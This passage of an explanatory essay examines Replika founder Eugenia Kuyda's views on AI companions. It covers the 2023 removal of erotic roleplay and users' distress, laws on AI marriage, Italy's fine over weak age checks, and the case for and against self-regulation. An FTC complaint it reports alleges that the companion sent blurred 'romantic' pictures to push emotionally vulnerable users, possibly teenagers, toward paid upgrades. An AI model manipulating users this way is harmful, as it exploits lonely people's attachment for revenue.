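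A companion designed to disagree sometimes, or to ask for an apology after an insult, would give the user some practice at the harder parts of a relationship. It might also lose subscribers to more agreeable companions.

### The removal of erotic conversation

In early February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay, which had been a feature for subscribers, without warning users. Companions that had flirted the day before now responded with "let's change the subject".

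Users described this as rejection. A 62-year-old man quoted in *People are getting AI chatbots "pregnant" and raising virtual children* compared it to someone he loved saying "let's just be friends" and acting like a different person. On Reddit, moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

According to Kahn, Kuyda attributed the removal to the company's need to make its chatbots safe and commercially acceptable for most of its users. De Freitas and colleagues describe it as a response to an order from the Italian data protection authority. Both accounts could be true, since the order would explain the timing and the commercial motive would explain why a ruling in one country changed the product everywhere.

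On 24 March 2023 the company let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original companions, with erotic roleplay. Newer users didn't get that choice. Kuyda told Decoder that users could also keep an older model. Meanwhile the company had launched Blush, a separate app for romantic and sexual relationships with chatbots.

De Freitas and colleagues used the episode as a natural experiment. They collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023 and had language models classify the emotions in them. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The number of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the models had classed as sad, and found that in 40 of them users tied their sadness to losing their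 Replika altogether.

These figures can't show how many people the change hurt, because upset people post more and Reddit regulars aren't typical users. But the share of negative posts didn't rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the reaction was to this change in particular.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps, who imagined an update. Where the companion turned cold, expected mourning averaged 51 points out of 100, or 39 if the company offered a way back to the old version. Where the companion stayed the same and there was no such offer, it was about 8. So Replika's remedy probably helped, but it was a good deal worse than not making the change. (These people were only imagining a loss, and real ones may feel different.)

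Something similar happened later to ChatGPT users. One of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected is from a user who had been "happily married for 10 months" and couldn't stop crying when the chatbot rejected them after a change of model.

This complicates Kuyda's condition, because whether an AI marriage makes someone happier in the long run depends partly on product decisions the company hasn't made yet. Human spouses change too, but a filter can change all of the company's AI spouses on the same day.

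### How many users are romantic, and who pays

Kuyda has played down the romantic side of Replika, telling Decoder that few people use it for romance. The available figures are much higher. De Freitas and colleagues, citing a 2022 Harvard case study, say that roughly half of users are in romantic relationships with their companion. In their own surveys, 37% of 101 users recruited on Reddit called their Replika a partner, as did 49% of 120 users recruited through Replika's official channels with the chief executive's help.

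None of these numbers is a good estimate for today. The case study predates both the removal and Blush, and people who answer surveys in fan communities are probably more attached than most users. Tens of millions of people have signed up for Replika, but most don't pay, and choosing a romantic status required a subscription. Romantic users could therefore be a small share of everyone who has tried the app but a large share of its paying users.

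At the time of the study, the company charged $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life for a subscription that let users make the companion a partner or a spouse. The app's description of the spouse setting invited them to "exchange vows and roleplay married life". In her answer to Patel, Kuyda was describing something that users do, but her company offered and sold it. She also told New York Magazine, "We wanted to build Her", a reference to a film about a man who falls in love with his AI.

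There is still little research on users who treat the relationship as a marriage. *Love, marriage, pregnancy* (Djufril, Frampton and Knobloch-Westerwick, 2025) surveyed 29 Replika users aged 16 to 72, all of whom described their relationship as romantic. Many said they were in love, and their roleplay often included marriage, a shared home and pregnancy, according to Futurism. One 66-year-old man said his Replika "was and is pregnant with my babies".

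The survey was anonymous, which may have made people franker about something they would hide from friends. It gives a good idea of what commitment to a chatbot can involve. But it covered only 29 people, all using one app and all already in romantic relationships with their chatbots, so it can't show how common such marriages are or whether they leave people happier, the one thing Kuyda's condition depends on.

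### Will the stigma fade?

In July 2023 Kuyda predicted that the stigma around AI relationships would soon fade, as it had for online dating. In the early 2000s, she said, people were ashamed to say they had met online, and "now everyone does it". She repeated the forecast in 2024, when she told Hinchliffe and Abrams that dismissing AI relationships was often a "knee-jerk reaction" and that people should ask what the relationships do for those who have them.

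Romantic use of chatbots has spread. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that by late 2025 about one in five American adults had used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner. It also describes a Japanese wedding planner who holds at least one ceremony a month for people marrying virtual characters.

AI relationships still seem far from widely accepted. Some users in *Digital Companionship* were ashamed of their AI relationships. A parent in the Reddit community wrote about coming out to the family, "My oldest just stared at me like I said I married Siri."

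Online dating isn't a very close precedent either. People who met online married spouses their parents could meet, and after a few years it hardly mattered how the couple had met. A marriage to an AI stays visibly different for as long as it lasts. The precedent fits best when the AI relationship is a stepping stone that leads the user to a relationship with a person.

Even so, Kuyda has a point about the harm shame does. A user who hides the relationship has nobody to talk to when the companion changes overnight, and friends who don't know about the relationship can't notice that the user is withdrawing.

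### What the law says

US law doesn't recognise marriage between a human and an AI, but companies sell symbolic substitutes. *People Are 'Marrying' Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them* (Parham, 2026) describes, for example, a $15 "certificate of commitment" sold on a site called OpenVows.

Legal marriage would add rights such as a say in medical decisions, inheritance without a will and a spouse's privilege in court. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) argues against allowing it even with a companion far safer and more capable than today's. She argues that marriage creates obligations on both sides and joins families, and that a relationship that lasts only while a company allows it and the user keeps paying is "a subscription rather than a bond tested by time". Her objection applies even if Kuyda's condition is met, because it concerns what marriage does for people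 beyond the couple. She proposes narrower legal protections for people in these relationships instead. Given what happened in 2023, one such protection could be a right to notice before a company alters a companion.

State legislators have mostly chosen broader measures. Parham counts 23 bills since 2022 on the rights AI systems could have, and reports that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood. These bans would indirectly obstruct marriage to an AI, since marriage law deals with persons. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature because they settle the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues.

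A Missouri bill went further and expressly denied AI systems the rights of a spouse. It passed the state Senate, but a House committee unanimously voted it down in May 2026. Its sponsor, Joe Nicola, plans to file a similar bill for the session that starts in January.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is just as explicit. Under the bill, no AI could be a spouse or domestic partner, and any attempt to marry one would be "void" and have "no legal effect". The bill sets no penalty for holding a ceremony and wouldn't stop an app from selling a spouse setting, so it wouldn't prohibit the kind of marriage Kuyda was defending.

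Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the bill in October 2025. The technology committee held three hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, at which the industry group TechNet testified against it, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. In August 2026 the bill was still pending while Claggett revised it. On 9 November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state was unlikely to pass AI rules before the legislature's December deadline. If the bill doesn't pass by then, it will lapse with the 2025–26 session and have to be reintroduced.

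## The MindSite interview: who should set the rules for AI companions

Kuyda would rather legislators stayed out of AI companionship. The German reporter Tasnim Rödder interviewed her for MindSite News in early October 2025, shortly before California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots. Kuyda told her she didn't like such laws and that rules should come "from inside the industry". She expected companies to work with researchers and develop better standards through practice. She didn't say who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

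Kuyda does think companies have obligations. When Rödder suggested that she was leaving a lot to users, Kuyda answered that the responsibility lies with the founders of companion apps. She also said that filters for suicide, self-harm and hate speech "have to exist". She therefore agrees with the legislators on some of what companies should do, but disagrees with them about whether anyone should be able to force companies to do it.

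### The deaths linked to other chatbots

Rödder replied that the existing filters were apparently not enough. Two teenagers had died by suicide, Sewell Setzer, 14, after a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, after long conversations with ChatGPT. Both families sued. Rödder asked how Kuyda could rule out something similar at Replika.

"We can't guarantee that," Kuyda said, and thanked God that nothing like it had happened at Replika so far. She credited a strong safety team and models that now detect danger earlier.

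No company could honestly have given the guarantee. But Replika has been linked to more harm than she implied. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) lists the attempted assassination of Queen Elizabeth II among the serious incidents involving chatbots, because the would-be assassin, Jaswant Chail, had been talking to a Replika-based companion. Italy's data protection authority also refers to documented cases of self-harm associated with Replika, but gives no details. Neither source shows that Replika caused these events, and Kuyda may be right that no user has died in similar circumstances. It would be hard for her to know, though, because inquests and medical records rarely note whether someone had been using a chatbot.

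Luck probably isn't enough at Replika's scale. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that suicidal thoughts or intent come up in about 0.15% of ChatGPT use. If the same share of Replika's roughly 2 million users raised the subject in a week, the filters would have to handle about 3,000 people, and lonely people may well raise it more often.

Rödder also asked what Kuyda, as a mother and a founder, hoped the courts would decide. She said justice meant looking at all the facts and understanding what could have been done differently. She didn't believe that Character.AI's chief executive "wanted to kill anyone", but said that if the company had no safety measures, it had to change something. The families complained of inadequate protection, so nobody needed to show that he intended harm. A few minutes earlier, Kuyda had asked what regulation could really do. Here she described something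 useful that the law does, since courts ask much the same question about what could have been done differently in negligence cases.

### What changed after 2024

She has become more skeptical of regulation. On Decoder in August 2024, she said regulators were right to act early to protect minors. A few months later, she told Masters of Scale that the field was changing so fast that it was "almost impossible to regulate", and that she wouldn't know where to start. She hoped instead that the public would learn what the technology can do to them, and that founders, most of whom she considered well-intentioned, would think harder about the risks.

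By October 2025 she was objecting on principle as well. Her earlier doubt was whether officials could understand the technology well enough to write good rules, and an official who did understand it could have answered that. Saying that the rules belong to the industry leaves less room for an answer. (She was reportedly still Replika's largest shareholder.)

Kuyda has kept saying that children shouldn't use Replika, that founders should think about harm, and that research and media coverage help. She also hasn't opposed every ban. Only two months earlier, she had called for one on advertising in companion apps. A voluntary standard couldn't achieve that, because the companies that make money from advertising would be the least likely to sign up.

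### Children and the age gate

Kuyda told Masters of Scale that one way to get companions wrong is "to experiment with kids". Nobody knows yet whether today's companions are good or bad for children, she said, and children meet other people at school anyway. She expects someone will eventually build companions that help children grow, but she wants to keep children away from AI companions until then.

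The long-term effects on adults are uncertain too, so her argument depends on what company the user would have without the AI. A housebound widower may have nobody to talk to, while a teenager usually has classmates. The distinction is reasonable, but it is weaker for teenagers whose classmates mistreat them.

To keep children out, Replika mostly relies on users to state their age, without requiring proof. Rödder pointed out that she only had to state her age to sign up, and suggested an ID check like a bank's. Kuyda disagreed, saying she didn't see what Replika was doing that would require one. She said most users were over 30 and many were over 40. She added that people don't want to show ID because the company would then have to store it alongside extremely sensitive conversations.

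The second reason doesn't help much. Even if only 1% of the 30 million people who have signed up were minors, that would be 300,000 children. The company also relies on most users to report their own ages, so children who lied would appear in its figures as adults.

Her privacy argument is much better. It would be terrible if a database linking people's names to their confessions leaked. In the same month as the interview, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor. Rödder objected that Kuyda was already testing a version of Replika that connects to users' email, calendars and purchases, which is sensitive data too. That weakens the claim that Replika avoids collecting sensitive data, but it doesn't justify collecting more.

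Kuyda also asked which website demands ID, and called the idea "crazy". Pornography sites in some places already did. Britain had required them to check ages since July 2025, and many US states had similar laws. Kuyda herself had said that legislators would have to ban pornography before they could ban companions. Legislators have mostly restricted access to it by age instead, which is what Rödder was proposing for Replika.

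There are also age checks that are stricter than typing in a birthday but less demanding than showing a passport. A separate company can check a user's age and pass on only a yes or no, though someone still has to handle the documents. OpenAI has announced that it will estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and let adults it misjudges verify their age. Luka told the Italian authority in 2023 that payment card details would serve as an additional age check for a paid romantic version.

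Rödder noted that Replika restricts intimate content only in its free version and suggested that this could either protect people or tie them more closely to the app. Kuyda answered, "If it helps you feel better – why not?" That is a fair answer about adults, but it doesn't show that the paywall protects children, since a company that sells intimacy has reason to advertise it to everyone on the free version.

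### What the Italian authority found

Rödder also raised the fine that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on Replika. Kuyda said the matter "has been resolved", that the company was in contact with the authority, and that it was mainly about simple things, such as whether Replika had an age gate, which she said it now does.

Garante privacy's decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), gives a fuller account. On 2 February 2023 the authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked the app there. In June 2023 the authority agreed to suspend the order if Luka met six conditions. These included an age gate on every sign-up page, a waiting period so that a child who had been refused couldn't immediately enter a different birthday, and a way for users to report inappropriate replies.

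In February 2024 the authority notified Luka of the alleged violations. Luka filed no defence. The authority then found, in April 2025, that the company had broken EU data protection law in three main ways as of the day of the block:

- **Legal basis.** A company must have a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, for each use it makes of personal data. Luka's privacy policy mentioned grounds only in general terms and didn't connect them to particular uses. It gave none for developing the language model.
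- **Transparency.** The policy was available only in English, didn't say how long Luka kept data, and didn't make clear that the service was for adults only.
- **Age checks.** Sign-up asked for a name, an email address and a gender. Nothing blocked users who then said they were children, and the chatbot could give them sexually explicit replies.

The authority dropped another allegation, about children's consent, because Luka didn't officially offer Replika to children. Garante privacy put the fine at €5 million in *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025.

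Luka had told the authority that the mobile app had an age gate before the block. The authority found otherwise, and Kuyda's "now we do" fits that finding better than her company's claim.

The new age gate didn't work well either. When the authority tested it for the April 2025 decision, users could change their date of birth after signing up without another check. A child could get around the 24-hour waiting period by opening a private browser window and using another email address. If users said they were under 18, the app asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

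Kuyda is partly right that these were simple things. Translating a privacy policy isn't hard, and Luka had fixed the description of its legal grounds by February 2024. But if an age gate is so simple, it's hard to see why a service for adults that offered erotic roleplay had no working one until a regulator blocked the service. That lapse, at Kuyda's own company while she was running it, is probably the best single piece of evidence against leaving the rules to the industry.

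Kuyda told Masters of Scale in late 2024 that Replika doesn't train its models on users' conversations. But in May 2023 Luka had told the Italian authority that it improved its model using short excerpts from conversations, along with users' reactions, after removing names and other identifying details. The practice may have changed in between, or Kuyda may not have counted excerpts with identifying details removed. The authority left the question of whether this was lawful to a separate investigation, which it opened in May 2025.

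"Resolved" was too strong, because five months before Kuyda spoke, the authority had fined Luka, ordered further corrections and opened that second investigation. Luka appealed, and the authority's website still listed the appeal as pending in May 2026. No ruling appears to be public.

The appeal could succeed. PPC Land (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Rome court annulled the same authority's €15 million fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on a procedural point. Luka had also raised a procedural objection, arguing that the Dutch authority should lead the case because Luka had staff in the Netherlands. The Italian authority rejected this because Luka hadn't named a Dutch company or given an address. Winning on procedure would save Luka €5 million but wouldn't show that the age gate worked.

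### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

In January 2025 three American advocacy groups (the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Luka for deceptive marketing and design. They alleged that Replika's advertisements misrepresented research, promised health benefits without evidence and used testimonials from people who didn't exist. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) adds that some advertisements targeted teenagers.

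The groups also accused Replika of pressing users to pay when they were most emotional. According to *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025), the groups described a companion sending a blurred "romantic" picture. When the user tapped on it, an offer of the premium version appeared. Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, said many teenagers get past the age limit. Replika didn't respond to Chow's requests for comment.

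These are allegations by campaigners, and no court has tested them. The one about research is plausible because Kuyda has misdescribed the studies she cites. It would be easy to check whether the app sent blurred pictures, as alleged.

The FTC doesn't appear to have taken any public action on the complaint. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children, but Luka wasn't one of them (FTC, 2025), and the inquiry had no specific law enforcement purpose. The lack of action doesn't clear Replika, since the FTC has no duty to pursue every complaint, but it shows how little outside pressure the company has faced in the United States, where voluntary standards would matter most.

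### Can regulation only ban things?

"What can regulation really do?" Kuyda asked Rödder. "It can ban things." Italy began with something close to a ban, but the American laws on AI companions mostly require companies to do things, several of which she already accepts.

| Duty | Where the law requires it | Kuyda's position |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | California, New York | Accepts it, and says Replika does this |
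| Tell users that the companion is an AI | New York, for everyone, at the start and every three hours; California, for children and for adults who might be misled | Accepts the principle, and says Replika does this |
| Take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors | California | Accepts the aim, and wants no minors on Replika at all |
| Publish the crisis procedure and report on it to the state every year | California | Doesn't appear to have addressed it |
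| Pay damages to users harmed by a violation | California | Doesn't appear to have addressed it, but opposes legal regulation in general |
| Check users' identity documents | Neither state's companion law | Opposes it |

Neither law includes the ID check, the measure Kuyda argued against hardest. Beyond the practices she describes, California's SB 243 would mainly let outsiders see whether a company follows them and let users sue if it doesn't. Someone who believes that filters have to exist needs a separate reason to object to these additions.

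She could fairly say that parts of these laws won't achieve much. Fraser and colleagues point out that people who know they are talking to a chatbot can still become intensely attached to it, so a reminder every three hours will help only some of them.

China's 2026 rules on human-like AI go further by addressing emotional dependence itself. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to assess how dependent users were and step in when they showed signs of addiction. Providers also had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

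This danger worries Kuyda most, and Replika's own nudge to take a break is a milder version of the two-hour reminder. But a company can't assess dependence without closely watching its users' emotions, and in China the state supervises the company. Her privacy argument applies more strongly here than to an age check.

### The case for self-regulation and the case against it

Companies know their products and can change them in days, while legislators may lack the expertise and can take years to correct a mistake. Fraser and colleagues, who favour regulation, concede this. They compared the laws in California and New York, an Australian code and OpenAI's own safety measures, and judged OpenAI's approach the most advanced in addressing unhealthy relationships with chatbots. OpenAI tells its models to respect users' relationships with other people and to respond to signs of emotional reliance,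 and it moves users in severe distress to a less emotive model. Neither state law requires any of these measures.

That is good support for Kuyda's view that the best ideas will come from inside the industry, but weaker support for leaving enforcement to the industry too. OpenAI strengthened its measures while facing lawsuits over deaths, so legal pressure may have contributed. Outsiders also can't see how consistently OpenAI applies these measures, and the company can withdraw them at any time. Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI restored ChatGPT's intimate features, with stronger safeguards, after users protested that it had become less affectionate.

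They also argue that companion companies have the wrong incentives. These companies earn money from users' attachment, but when it goes badly, users, families and health services bear most of the burden. Kuyda may be right that most founders mean well, but this argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions.

Companies that adopt limits voluntarily could also lose users to competitors. Rödder put the number of active companion apps at more than 300. If Replika and a dozen others agreed to end conversations at bedtime and drop manipulative goodbyes, users who wanted a clingier companion could download another app that evening, and the careful companies would lose money. A rule that binds every company would protect the careful ones from this, so a founder with Kuyda's views has a commercial reason to want one.

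Australia has tried a compromise in which the industry drafted its online safety code, but the regulator had to approve it and can enforce it with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Companies assess the risk that their chatbots will produce material such as sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, and those with high-risk systems must check users' ages. Fraser and colleagues consider this the most balanced of the approaches they compared. Ciriello has an honorary advisory role with the Australian regulator, which he and his co-authors disclose. The code barely addresses dependence, and a regulator that works so closely with companies may come to share their views. But it gives Kuyda most of what she asked for, since people inside the industry wrote the standards.

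Fraser and colleagues would add a general duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Companies would probably object that they couldn't tell in advance what the duty required, which is a serious objection for a small firm. Still, the duty is close to what Kuyda told Rödder about founders being responsible, except that users could hold them to it.
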